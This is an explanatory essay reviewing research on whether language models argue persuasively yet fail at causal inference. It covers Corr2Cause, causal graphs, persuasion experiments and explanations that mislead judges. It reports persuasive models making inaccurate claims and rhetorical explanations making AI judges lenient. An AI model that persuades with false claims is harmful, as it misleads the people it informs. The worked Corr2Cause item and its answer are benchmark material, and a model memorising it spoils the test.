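# Persuasive argument and failed causal inference in language models: testing whether the gap is real

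## The claim and the causal terms needed to test it

Large language models are programs trained on large amounts of text to predict the next word, then trained further to write answers, explanations and arguments on request. Readers often find this writing convincing, but researchers who test the models on causal inference, the task of working out from evidence what causes what, have reported many failures. Some observers conclude that a model can argue well about causes without being able to infer them. Others suspect that the failures reflect flaws in the tests.

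*Externalized CPDAG Summaries Improve LLM Causal Deduction* (Sun, Nogueira and colleagues, 2026) includes an example of the problem. The researchers told Qwen3.5-27B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, which pairs among five variables, A to E, correlate and which pairs become independent once the values of other variables are known. They then asked whether A and C must have a common effect. The correct answer is yes, because D must be an effect of both. The model wrote about 47,000 characters of proof-style reasoning and concluded that A and C have no common effect. When the researchers had it write down a causal graph in a fixed form before answering, it found D and answered correctly.

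The researchers picked this one item to illustrate their method, and they did not measure whether anyone found the 47,000 characters persuasive. But it does combine a long, orderly explanation with a wrong causal conclusion, which is what people worry about.

### What the claim says

The claim is that a model's skill at arguing does not predict its skill at causal inference on unfamiliar material. This can be read in two ways. Across models, it would mean that ranking models by quality of argument gives little help in ranking them by causal inference, which matters to someone choosing a model. Within one model, it would mean that a good explanation is no sign that its conclusion is right, which matters to someone reading an answer. Either could hold without the other. For example, developers tend to improve many skills at once, so newer models might get better at both arguing and causal inference,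 while the polish of any single answer still would not indicate whether it was correct.

The claim includes the phrase "unfamiliar material" because models are trained on a great deal of text about known causes. A model that explains why smoking damages lungs may be repeating that text.

### Where "jagged" comes from

A language model's abilities are usually called "jagged" when it does well on some tasks and poorly on others that seem no harder to people. The word comes from a field experiment that circulated as a working paper in September 2023 and was later published as *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2026). In the experiment, 758 consultants at the Boston Consulting Group worked with no AI, with OpenAI's GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and a short introduction to prompting. On 18 tasks that suited the model, consultants with GPT-4 completed 12.2%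 more of the work and did it 25.1% faster, with better results.

Access to GPT-4 made consultants less accurate on a separate brand-strategy case, which the researchers had chosen to lie outside the model's abilities. *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026), from the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, reports that 84.5% of consultants without AI answered correctly, compared with 70.6% of those with GPT-4 and 60% of those who also had the introduction to prompting. The case combined a spreadsheet with interview notes. GPT-4 handled the numbers but missed a clue in the interviews, and consultants tended to trust its analysis and reach the wrong conclusion. Tasks within and beyond GPT-4's abilities looked about equally hard to people, which is why the boundary between them is called a "jagged technological frontier".

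"Jagged intelligence" followed on 25 July 2024, when the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy posted it as his word for models that solve complex mathematics problems yet get wrong which of 9.11 and 9.9 is larger. O'Toole (2026), in *Phrase*, a note to the American Dialect Society's mailing list, reproduces the exchange that followed. Ethan Mollick, who co-wrote the consultant study, replied three minutes later with a link to it, and Karpathy answered that he might have come across it. The meaning had shifted, because the consultant study measured people working with a model, whereas Karpathy was talking about the model alone.

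Melanie Mitchell, who works on AI and cognitive science at the Santa Fe Institute, uses the word in Karpathy's sense in *Jagged Intelligence*, published in The Yale Review in June 2026. She writes that one kind of skill can often predict ability at similar skills in people, but not in AI systems. An employer who hears a candidate explain a subject well has some reason to expect sound judgement about it. If Mitchell is right, the employer has much less reason to expect sound judgement from a model that explains the subject equally well. Her observation is general, though, and she does not contrast argument with causal inference. She also thinks that current tests are deeply flawed, partly because test questions leak into training data and partly because models can reach right answers for wrong reasons, so her essay can be cited as easily to doubt the gap as to support it.

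### Causal graphs with three variables

A causal graph is a diagram whose arrows run from direct causes to their effects. Most researchers forbid loops, so that nothing can cause itself, which makes the graph a directed acyclic graph, or DAG. When two variables X and Y are connected only through a third variable M, M can be a mediator, a confounder or a collider, depending on which way the arrows point.

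| M is a | Arrows | Do X and Y correlate? | Do they correlate once M is known? | Example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mediator | X → M → Y (or the reverse) | Yes | No | Rain wets the road, and the wet road lengthens braking distance |
| Confounder (common cause) | X ← M → Y | Yes | No | Hot weather raises both ice cream sales and swimming pool attendance |
| Collider (common effect) | X → M ← Y | No | Yes | Ability and parental wealth each help an applicant into university |

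The fourth column covers conditional independence. X and Y are conditionally independent given M if, once M is known, learning X does not change the probabilities for Y, so P(Y | X, M) = P(Y | M). For example, if temperature is the only link between ice cream sales and swimming, then someone who knows the day's temperature can't better predict how full the pool is by also learning the ice cream sales.

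Colliders behave the opposite way, since conditioning on a common effect can make independent causes dependent. Suppose someone tosses two fair coins and a bell rings if at least one lands heads. The coins are independent. But in the rounds where the bell rang, the first coin shows heads with probability 2/3, and if the second coin shows tails, that probability rises to 1. *Mental Models of Causal Structure in Economics and Psychology* (2026) gives the university example, in which ability and parental wealth correlate among admitted students even if they are unrelated in the population. Economists and psychologists call this collider bias.

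Correlations carry some information about causes because the three structures don't all produce the same correlations. Suppose A and B are independent and each correlates with C. A and B have no direct link, since one would make them correlate. The correlation between A and C therefore cannot run through B, so A and C must be directly linked, and so must B and C. These two links can point in four ways. Three of them, A → C → B, A ← C ← B and A ← C → B, would make A and B correlate, which they don't. That leaves A → C ← B, so we can conclude that A causes C without running an experiment.

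Suppose instead that A and C correlate but become independent once B is known. Then A and C have no direct link, and their correlation runs through B. This rules out the collider A → B ← C, which would leave A and C uncorrelated. Three graphs remain: the chain A → B → C, the chain A ← B ← C, and the fork A ← B → C. A causes B in the first, and B causes A in the other two. More observations of these three variables won't distinguish the graphs, so the data can't establish the direction of any arrow. Some weaker claims do follow, such as that B is not a common effect of A and C.

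The two chains and the fork make up a Markov equivalence class, which is the set of all causal graphs that imply the same pattern of correlations and independences. A causal claim follows from the pattern only if it is true in every graph of the class. *Can Large Language Models Infer Causation from Correlation?* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2023) introduced Corr2Cause, a benchmark built on this rule, and the question that Qwen3.5-27B got wrong is one of its items. Researchers often summarise a class in a single drawing called a CPDAG, in which a link has an arrow only if it points the same way in every graph of the class. The CPDAG for the collider example has two arrows, while the one for the chains and the fork is A — B — C, with no arrows.

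Both deductions assume that no hidden variable affects two of the listed ones. If some hidden H causes both A and C, and B causes C, then A and B are still independent and each still correlates with C, yet A has no effect on C. The deductions also assume faithfulness, which means that an independence in the data reflects a missing connection in the graph and not two effects that happen to cancel exactly. Jin and colleagues handle hidden variables by telling the model that the variables form a closed system. One of the everyday stories they had GPT-4 write around their puzzles moves from correlations among junk food, television and obesity to the conclusion that junk food directly affects obesity. That conclusion is valid inside the closed system but would be rash to draw from a survey, because we seldom know that the variables in real data form a closed system.

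These terms are enough to locate the mistake in the 47,000 characters. A path between two variables transmits correlation unless something blocks it. Knowing the middle variable of a chain or fork blocks the path. A collider blocks the path unless the collider itself, or something it causes, is known. (The graphical test that applies this rule to every path is called d-separation.) The question stated that B and D are independent given A and C. To check whether a link between A and D would conflict with that statement, the model examined the path B → E ← A — D. The collider on this path is E, which blocks the path because its value is not given. Knowing A also blocks it. The model mistook A for the collider, so it judged the path open and ruled out the link between A and D. Without that link, A affects D only through C, and D no longer qualifies as a common effect of A and C, because the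 benchmark requires both to cause it directly. A reader who does not check the arrows is unlikely to notice that the model confused A with E.

### Recalling, deducing and discovering causes

People use "causal reasoning" for several activities, and success at one of them is weak evidence about the rest.

Jin and colleagues distinguish empirical knowledge, such as remembering that a hot stove burns, from what they call pure causal reasoning, which means deducing a causal conclusion from stated evidence by formal rules. The three-variable arguments above are examples of pure causal reasoning, and they hold whatever A, B and C stand for. Part of the skill is recognising when no conclusion follows from the evidence.

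Discovering a mechanism by experiment is different again, because someone has to decide what to change before the evidence exists. Setting a variable by hand cuts it off from its usual causes, which gives an experimenter information that an observer cannot get. For example, no amount of observation can distinguish the two chains from the fork, but one intervention on B can. Only C responds under A → B → C, only A responds under A ← B ← C, and both respond under A ← B → C. The Yale Review essay emphasizes this difference between experiment and observation. Mitchell describes people as "constantly intervening in the world", while a language model in its basic training predicts the next word. Models that run code or control instruments can intervene too, so whether a given system does this well has to be tested.

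Recall is hard to exclude from a test of deduction. If a question gives correlations between smoking, tar and cancer and asks what causes what, a model can answer from memory and ignore the correlations. Test builders therefore use letters or invented words. But such puzzles don't resemble the work of a doctor or a policy analyst, and a model that fails them may not fail at tasks where it can legitimately use background knowledge.

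### Unfamiliar material and separable abilities

The technical term for unfamiliar is "out-of-distribution", which means differing from the training data in a way that matters to the task. To use the term clearly, one has to specify the training data and the difference. For example, Jin and colleagues trained some models further on Corr2Cause questions, then tested them on the same kind of question with the hypothesis reworded or the alphabet reversed, so that A, B and C became Z, Y and X. These changes don't matter to a person who knows the method, but they make the questions different from the ones the model trained on. They also described the whole benchmark as out-of-distribution for the models of 2023. That may not be true of a model from 2026, which may have trained on the questions because they have been public ever since.

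In neuropsychology, a dissociation is evidence that two abilities are separable, meaning that a system can have one without the other. After brain surgery in 1953, the patient known as H.M. could still repeat a short string of digits but could no longer form lasting new memories of facts and events. His case alone could be explained if forming lasting memories is simply harder, so that any damage would impair it first. But the patient K.F., whom the neuropsychologists Elizabeth Warrington and Tim Shallice described around 1970, could repeat only a digit or two, yet his long-term learning was normal. A difference in difficulty can't explain both cases. Such a pair, in which one case shows ability A without B and the other shows B without A, is called a double dissociation.

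A model that argues well but infers causes badly would supply at most one half of such a pair. The more informative counterpart would be a language model, or a way of training or prompting one, in which causal inference holds up while argument deteriorates. The causal discovery programs that statisticians use compute an equivalence class and cannot argue at all. They show that a machine can infer causes without being able to argue, but they provide little evidence about how the two abilities are related inside a language model.

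### Two readings of the gap

On the separate-abilities reading, training on text has taught models to produce good explanations but not to work out causes as reliably. On the artifact reading, the gap comes largely from how researchers measure it. An evaluation artifact is a score difference caused by a test's design, scoring or conditions rather than by the ability the test is meant to measure. Such artifacts can produce unequal scores on two tests even when both tests depend on the same ability.

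The Qwen3.5-27B case fits either reading. The model wrote a long, orderly answer but lost track of the graph it was writing about, which suggests that persuasive writing and causal inference are separate abilities. But the same model found the common effect once it had a fixed form with fields for links and colliders, so it may have had the ability all along. Neither result is decisive, because the form may supply part of the skill that it seems to uncover.

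A model's final answer sometimes contradicts its own working. *FLEx* (2026) includes a puzzle in invented words, in which Blorn causes Fizo, either Blorn or Fizo causes Plim, and a chain runs from Plim to Jext. Given that Plim has occurred, the question is whether Jext would still occur without Fizo. It would, because Plim shows that Blorn occurred, and Blorn is enough. The model's working concludes that Jext would still occur, but its final answer is "no". The working is also faulty, because it has Fizo occurring after the question has ruled it out. Still, scoring only the final word would give this answer a different grade from scoring the sentence before it. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) takes the artifact reading further, locating the failure in the yes-or-no answer itself, with the causal direction still readable from the model's internal state.

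The wording of a request matters too. Okumura (2026), in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution*, put six business scenarios to OpenAI's GPT 5.5, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. When the prompt asked whether a correlation showed that adopting AI had caused an improvement, the models usually named confounders, reverse causation and similar problems. When it asked for practical management advice, they mostly left such warnings out, but a one-sentence request to reconsider the causal relationships usually brought them back. Okumura infers that the models were able to identify these problems but the practical setting suppressed that ability. However, five of the six practical prompts did not restate the correlation, so the models had no finding to be cautious about. The sixth did restate it, and the models mostly remained cautious.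 Okumura attributes this to that prompt's more open wording, which asked how to judge the matter. Because the prompt differed from the others in both ways, the experiment cannot show which difference was responsible.

The readings make different predictions. If the abilities are separate, the gap should persist when researchers change the answer format, allow more intermediate reasoning, or score the argument and the inference on the same material. Models that argue better should not reliably infer better, and a model's explanations for its wrong answers should be about as convincing as those for its right ones. There should also be cases where causal inference improves while argument does not, or holds steady while argument gets worse. If the gap is an artifact, it should shrink when both skills are tested under the same conditions on equally familiar and equally difficult material, and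 any remaining gap should vary with the test format. The answer could differ between kinds of causal reasoning; for example, a gap in deduction could be mostly due to format while a gap in discovery by experiment is real.

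## Measuring how well models argue and explain

Testing these predictions requires a measure of how well a model argues. People who say a model argues well may mean that its text is fluent, that it is coherent, that it changes people's minds, or that its claims are true. Researchers measure each of these qualities differently, and a text can score well on one and badly on another.

### Fluency, coherence, persuasiveness and accuracy

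Fluency is how smoothly a text reads. Researchers often estimate it with perplexity, which measures how improbable each word is according to a reference language model, so a lower score means smoother text. Coherence is how well the sentences together support the conclusion. Human raters can judge it, and a program trained to recognise entailment can estimate the probability that an explanation supports the stated answer.

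Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, measured both properties in explanations of answers to questions about images. For comparison, they included a template of empty phrases about examining the image carefully and considering all the relevant factors. The template had a perplexity of 32, compared with 45 to 60 for the genuine explanations, which made it the most fluent text by this measure. But the entailment program gave it a 0.2% probability of supporting the answer, compared with 49% to 70% for the genuine explanations. Human raters gave it 2.0 out of 5 for coherence, while the genuine explanations they read averaged 4.5. They also found it less readable, so perplexity is only a rough guide to fluency. The raters judged whether a text read as reasoning for the answer even if the answer was wrong, so an explanation of a wrong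 answer could get full marks for coherence.

Persuasiveness, in the strict sense, is the change that a text or conversation causes in someone's beliefs or behaviour. Researchers measure it by comparing the beliefs or behaviour of people who have heard an argument with those of a control group who haven't. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) uses the word more loosely, as a synonym for plausibility, meaning how convincing and understandable an explanation seems to people. But readers can call an explanation convincing without changing their minds, so plausibility ratings can't replace a measurement of that change.

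An explanation can also be accurate in two senses: it is factually accurate if its claims about the world are true, and faithful if it describes how the model actually reached its answer. Fact-checkers can test factual accuracy claim by claim, but faithfulness is harder to test because nobody can directly observe how the model decides. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis, notes that researchers rely on indirect measures with different assumptions, so their conclusions can vary between tasks and models. A related measure, counterfactual simulatability, is whether people who have read an explanation can predict the model's behaviour in other cases. For example, if a model's explanation is that it rejected a loan because the applicant's income was too low, readers should be able to predict that it will approve the same applicant with a much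 higher income.

| Property | Question | Usual instrument | A high score is compatible with |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fluency | Does the text read smoothly? | Perplexity, readability formulas | Empty phrases |
| Coherence | Do the sentences support the stated conclusion? | Human ratings, entailment programs | A wrong conclusion |
| Persuasiveness | Does it change belief or behaviour? | Attitudes or donations, compared with a control group | False claims |
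| Factual accuracy | Are the individual claims true? | Fact-checking | A bad inference from true claims |
| Faithfulness | Does it describe how the model reached its answer? | Indirect measures | A wrong answer, correctly accounted for |

### Persuading people in conversation

There is strong evidence that recent models are persuasive in the strict sense. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared models with several kinds of human persuader. Most of the researchers work at the University of Oxford or the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. Their four experiments ran from October 2025 to May 2026 and covered 18,978 typed conversations with 6,923 online survey participants. The researchers first circulated the results in June 2026 and later added a follow-up survey from September.

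In three of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy position on a scale from 0 to 100, chatted with a persuader for a median of 14 minutes, and then rated it again. They were not told whether the persuader was a human or a model. A control group chatted with ChatGPT-4o about a neutral topic. The persuading models included Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.6, GPT-5.4, Grok 4.20 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all instructed to persuade by giving information. Compared with the control conversations, the models shifted attitudes by about 13 points, more than any group of human persuaders did.

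| Human persuaders | Number | Shift in attitudes (points) | Models' lead (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

(The models' lead over coached debaters comes from a single experiment, while the other leads pool all three.)

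The debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and they included 4 world champions and 11 continental champions. They voted on which positions everyone would argue, spent about eight paid hours preparing, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Later, 43 of them returned for coaching, in which they practised against the AI that had beaten them. They could also see what the AI would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. Their average effect rose by 1.0 point, which was too small to distinguish from chance.

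The fourth experiment measured behaviour. Participants received a £1 bonus and could donate any part of it to Save the Children after chatting with Claude Opus 4.6 or with one of 18 canvassers. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised money for the charity from 2016 to 2023. Compared with a control conversation, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and the model by 21.3 pence.

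These effects mostly faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, a median of 10 months after the political conversations, the models' effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which the researchers could not distinguish from zero. Neither the model nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months later.

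Much of the models' lead came from how fast they could write. Their replies averaged 294 words and appeared in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers held the models to roughly human length and speed, their lead over the coached debaters disappeared (0.0 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.7 to 1.6). The test also favoured fast writers because people could not paste in prepared text. So persuasion, the strong half of the jagged profile, also depends on test conditions. But a model that ties with coached championship debaters is still a very good persuader, and anyone who considers the gap an artifact has to explain why such a model would fail at causal inference.

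### Persuasion and factual accuracy

The speed limit also cut the checkable factual claims the models made per conversation from about 37 to 12. Across the 13 groups of human and AI persuaders in the first two experiments, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect, and the number of accurate claims accounted for 75%. Participants hardly noticed errors. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had a correlation of only 0.05 with participants' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up.

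Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had earlier examined the link between persuasion and accuracy in more detail in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. Between December 2024 and May 2025, they had 19 models try to persuade 76,977 British adults on 707 political issues. A version of GPT-4o with web search then rated the accuracy of 466,769 claims from the conversations. Its ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers on a sample. It rated 81% of the claims as accurate.

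Asking a model to focus on facts and evidence was the most persuasive of eight strategies, beating even a plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible. But it made some models less accurate. With this instruction, 62% of the claims by the March 2025 version of GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The researchers also compared versions of the same models and several ways of adapting them:

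| Change | Persuasive effect (points) | Accurate claims (percentage points) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o of March 2025 instead of August 2024 | +3.5 | −12.5 |
| Choosing the reply that a second model predicts will persuade most (Llama 3.1) | +2.3 | −2.2 |
| Further training on successful persuasive conversations (Llama 3.1) | +0.3 (not significant) | +4.9 |
| Telling the model to use made-up information (Llama 3.1, 405B) | −0.7 (not significant) | −2.5 |

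The two middle rows are close to a double dissociation. One way of adapting Llama made it more persuasive but less accurate, and the other made it more accurate but not noticeably more persuasive. These results separate persuasion from factual accuracy, but they provide little evidence about causal inference.

More persuasive models aren't always less accurate. When Hackenburg and colleagues gave models of different sizes the same conversational training, the larger ones were both more persuasive and more accurate. Telling a model to make things up did not make it more persuasive. The researchers therefore think inaccuracy is more likely a by-product of whatever makes models persuasive than a cause of their persuasiveness. Persuasive models may be less accurate because they have to supply many facts and run out of correct ones.

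### Do explanations help people catch errors?

Policy debates seldom have a known right answer, so these experiments can't show whether people are more easily persuaded of right conclusions than wrong ones. Other researchers have tested this on questions with known answers, by showing people an AI's answer either alone or with an explanation. If a good explanation is a sign of a right answer, explanations should help people accept the AI's right answers and reject its wrong ones.

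*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) found no significant benefit from showing people explanations alongside a model's predictions. In the study, 320 people predicted either whether a student would pass a course or whether someone earned more than a certain income. Everyone saw a prediction from GPT-4o, which was right about 70% of the time. A quarter of the participants saw only the prediction, and the rest also saw an explanation in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. Participants' accuracy did not differ significantly between these groups.

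People who read neutral explanations followed the AI significantly more often than those who saw only its prediction. Persuasive explanations also produced an increase, but it was not statistically significant, and it tapered off for extremely persuasive explanations, perhaps because readers found them unconvincing. An exploratory analysis suggests that much of the extra reliance occurred when the AI was wrong, so following it more often may not have improved people's accuracy, even though the AI was mostly accurate.

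Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, found that ChatGPT-5's explanations greatly improved students' scores on logical reasoning questions from the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools. They gave 80 university students ten questions along with ChatGPT-5's answers, choosing the questions so that six of the answers were right and four were wrong. Students who saw only the answers got 48.5% of the questions right, while those who also read ChatGPT-5's explanations got 72.5%. That was higher than the model's own score of 60% and the 55.5% scored by students who read explanations by human experts.

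With explanations, students agreed with 89.2% of the model's right answers and corrected 47.5% of its wrong ones, so their accuracy was 0.6 × 89.2 + 0.4 × 47.5 = 72.5%. Without explanations, they agreed with 62.5% of the right answers and corrected 27.5% of the wrong ones, so their accuracy was 48.5%. Of the 24-point gain, 16 points came from accepting more right answers and 8 from correcting more wrong ones. Those 8 points are the better evidence that the explanations helped students to reason, because students would have corrected fewer wrong answers if the explanations had merely been persuasive.

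The size of this benefit is uncertain, because each group had only 20 students and answered only ten questions. No group worked without AI, so we don't know how students would have done alone. Even with explanations, students left more than half of the model's errors uncorrected.

The same researchers found no comparable benefit on visual puzzles in which people choose the missing panel of a pattern. In one experiment, 27 students answered alone, then saw an AI's answer, and then saw either an explanation from Claude 3.7 Sonnet or a heat map from a different model. When they saw the AI's answer, their accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% and their confidence hardly changed. After the explanation or heat map, their accuracy was 48.8%, but their confidence had risen from 3.61 to 3.81 on a scale from 1 to 5.

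The results may conflict because some explanations are easier to check than others. An LSAT question contains everything needed to answer it, so readers can compare each step of an explanation with the text. A student's background and study habits don't settle whether the student passed, so even a careful reader may find nothing wrong with the explanation of a wrong prediction. On the visual puzzles, readers have to translate words back into shapes, which Cohen and colleagues suggest may add mental work. But they caution that their LSAT and puzzle experiments also used different models and explanations, so they can't tell which difference mattered.

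If ease of checking is what matters, causal puzzles such as those in Corr2Cause are hard to classify. They include all the evidence, as LSAT questions do, but checking an answer requires knowing how colliders block paths, which most readers don't know. An explanation might therefore help an expert find the mistake while making everyone else more confident in a wrong answer. Neither Marusich and colleagues nor Cohen and colleagues tested this.

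### AI judges and plausible explanations

Researchers often have models grade other models' answers because human graders are slow and expensive. Explanations easily mislead these AI judges, at least on questions about images. Cai and colleagues tested 14 models that can read both text and images on 180 questions about medical images, charts and other pictures. Each question came with a right or wrong answer, which the judge had to accept or reject. For each answer, the researchers varied only the explanation, which GPT-5.4 mini had written.

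Without explanations, the judges rejected 42.4% of the wrong answers on average. With a plain explanation they rejected 29.7%, and with step-by-step reasoning 28.6%. They also became less likely to reject right answers, so their overall accuracy fell by less than two points and did not reflect most of the change.

To find out whether the judges had become worse at telling right from wrong or just more lenient, Cai and colleagues used signal detection theory. Let CRR be the share of wrong answers that a judge correctly rejects, and IRR the share of right answers that it incorrectly rejects. Then

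d′ = z(CRR) − z(IRR) and c = ½[z(CRR) + z(IRR)],

where z converts a proportion into the matching point on a standard normal curve. A higher d′ means that the judge is better at separating right answers from wrong ones, and a lower c means that it accepts answers more readily. The average rates without explanations, 42.4% and 23.3%, give a d′ of about 0.54 and a c of about −0.46. The rates with plain explanations, 29.7% and 12.6%, give about 0.61 and −0.84. In other words, the explanations made the judges more lenient but hardly changed their ability to tell right from wrong. Cai and colleagues found the same pattern when they calculated both measures for each judge and averaged the results.

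Adding rhetoric to the explanations made little difference. When GPT-5.4 mini rewrote them using 41 persuasion techniques, including flattery and threats, the judges rejected 29.9% of the wrong answers, about as many as with a plain explanation. The template of empty phrases made the judges slightly stricter, and explanations borrowed from other questions made them much stricter. Specific support for the answer being judged therefore seems to have made the judges lenient.

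Two of the judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, rejected more wrong answers when the answers came with explanations, although Luna became more lenient on a second set of questions. The researchers set each judge to the lowest reasoning level its developer offered, which may have made some judges easier to mislead. But explanations still raised the ratings of wrong answers when the researchers asked the judges to reason before giving a verdict.

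A test that compares argument with causal inference could overrate both if it relies on an AI judge. The judge may rate an explanation highly because it supports the conclusion, and then accept the conclusion because of the explanation.

### What a persuasion score measures

A persuasion score measures an argument's effect on an audience. In the political experiments, the researchers chose the position and the model only had to argue for it. Many of the positions in the 2025 study came in sets of four on the same topic, two liberal and two conservative. A model can argue well for whichever position it receives without working out which one the evidence supports.

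Checking the facts in an argument doesn't test this either. Suppose a model argues for better street lighting by pointing out that burglaries fell the year after a city installed new lamps. That may be true, and it may persuade readers to support better lighting. But burglaries may already have been falling, or the city may have hired more police at the same time. The model would get a good persuasion score and a perfect accuracy score whether or not the lamps reduced burglaries.

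Comparing persuasion scores from 2026 with causal inference scores from 2023 is also misleading. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 are among the models that out-persuaded championship debaters, whereas many of the best-known failures at causal inference involve GPT-4 and older models. For a fair comparison, researchers need to test the same model on both skills, using causal inference problems whose true causal structure they know.

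## Testing whether models can infer causes from correlations

Corr2Cause tests whether models can infer causes from correlations. Jin and colleagues generated its questions from causal graphs, so the right answers follow from the graphs, not from human judgment. The variables are letters, so background knowledge doesn't help. In 2023 GPT-4 scored 29.1 out of 100, barely more than a program would get by answering yes every time. By 2026 several models scored above 85, but only after researchers had told them what procedure to follow.

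### From causal graphs to questions

Jin and colleagues first used a program to list every causal graph with two to six variables, treating graphs that differ only in their variable labels as the same. For each graph, the program used d-separation to find which pairs of variables are independent and which other variables must be known for the independence to hold. It then grouped graphs with the same independences into equivalence classes.

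| Variables | Distinct graphs | Equivalence classes | Questions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 12 |
| 3 | 6 | 5 | 90 |
| 4 | 31 | 20 | 720 |
| 5 | 302 | 142 | 8,520 |
| 6 | 5,984 | 2,207 | 198,630 |

Each class provides one premise, which lists in English the correlations and independences that all its graphs share. The program then made six hypotheses about each pair of variables: X directly causes Y, Y directly causes X, X indirectly causes Y, Y indirectly causes X, the two have a common effect, and the two have a common cause. Five variables form ten pairs, so each five-variable class yields 60 questions.

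The answer is "yes" only if the hypothesis holds in every graph of the class. "No" therefore means that the hypothesis does not follow from the premise, though it may still be true. Only 18.6% of the answers are "yes", because the premises often don't determine the direction of an arrow.

### Solving a question with the PC algorithm

One could answer a question by listing every graph that fits the premise, but this is laborious with more than three or four variables. The PC algorithm, named after Peter Spirtes and Clark Glymour, builds the CPDAG directly. Test item 590, the question from Sun and colleagues that Qwen3.5-27B got wrong in free text, shows how the algorithm works.

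The premise describes five variables, A through E. A and B are independent. C and E become independent once we know A and B. Once we know A and C, B and D become independent, and so do D and E. The other six pairs stay dependent whatever else we know. Does it follow that A and C have a common effect?

1. Find the links. Start with a link between every pair, which makes ten, and remove a link if any statement in the premise makes the pair independent. This removes A–B, B–D, C–E and D–E. The remaining links, A–C, A–D, A–E, B–C, B–E and C–D, form the skeleton.
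2. Find the colliders. Take each pair without a link and look at the neighbours they share. A shared neighbour is a collider if the pair is independent without our knowing it, because a mediator or common cause would keep them correlated until we did. A and B are independent with nothing else known, and they share C and E, so A → C ← B and A → E ← B. B and D share C, but they become independent only when C is among the known variables, so C is not a collider between them. The three remaining cases also turn out not to be colliders.
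3. Fill in the forced arrows. The link C–D has no direction yet. D → C would create the collider B → C ← D, which the previous step ruled out, so the arrow must be C → D. That leaves A–D. D → A would complete a loop from A to C to D and back to A, so the arrow must be A → D. (The general versions of these arguments are called Meek's rules.)
4. Check the hypothesis. A and C both have arrows into D, so they have a common effect. Every link now has a direction, which means that the class contains only this one graph, and the answer is yes.

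The item is hard because A and C are linked. The collider step considers only unlinked pairs, so it can't find A → D ← C. Both forced arrows are necessary, and the second arrow depends on the first. Someone who knows what a collider looks like but stops after the second step will answer no. So will someone who loses the A–D link early on, as Qwen3.5-27B did.

### The scores of 2023

In the test set that Jin and colleagues used in 2023, 15.23% of the questions had the answer yes. A program that always says no is right on the other 84.8%, so accuracy is a poor measure here. The researchers relied on F1, which combines precision, the share of a model's yes answers that are right, with recall, the share of valid hypotheses to which it says yes:

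F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Always answering "no" gives an F1 of zero. Always answering "yes" gives a recall of 100% and a precision of 15.23%, so the F1 is 2 × 0.1523 × 1 / (0.1523 + 1) = 0.264, or 26.4 on a scale of 100.

| Model or rule | Precision | Recall | F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always yes | 15.2 | 100.0 | 26.4 |
| GPT-3.5 | 17.8 | 27.8 | 21.7 |
| GPT-4 | 20.9 | 47.7 | 29.1 |
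| BART MNLI | 31.6 | 35.4 | 33.4 |

BART MNLI, the best of the 17 models, is an older and much smaller model specialised in judging whether one sentence follows from another. GPT-3 Curie said yes to everything, which gives a score of 26.4. Guessing with a fair coin would accept about half of the valid hypotheses and score about 23. Later papers often quote 20.4 as the score for random guessing, because Jin and colleagues give that figure for a uniform random baseline, but their baseline accepted only 31% of the valid hypotheses.

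GPT-4 accepted none of the valid claims of direct causation. It accepted every valid claim of a common cause, but also so many invalid ones that only 11.5% of its yes answers to these claims were right. Someone would answer in roughly this way if they had learned that correlation is not causation and that a third factor may be responsible, and applied this advice without working through the premise. The advice is sound for most real data and would look sensible in an essay, but it fails in Corr2Cause whenever the premise implies direct causation or rules out a common cause.

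The prompt also told the models to answer only "Yes" or "No", which left them no room to work through the problem. Jin and colleagues tried another prompt on GPT-3.5 that added an expert role, two examples and an instruction to think step by step. Its score rose from 21.7 to 25.4, still below the score from always answering "Yes".

### Fine-tuning and surface cues

Jin and colleagues also fine-tuned models by training them further on Corr2Cause questions, and these models did much better at first. RoBERTa-Large MNLI, another small model that specialises in judging whether one sentence follows from another, scored 94.7. Its score fell to 55.5 when the researchers reworded the hypotheses, for example by changing "directly causes" to "directly affects", and to 67.9 when they reversed the alphabet used to name the variables.

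A model that had learned the PC algorithm, or an equivalent procedure, should have kept most of its score. The researchers had also found cues that let a model guess the answer without inference. Phrases such as "a cause for", which occur only in hypotheses about indirect causes, appeared far more often in questions whose answer was no. So did fragments containing particular letters, such as "for D but".

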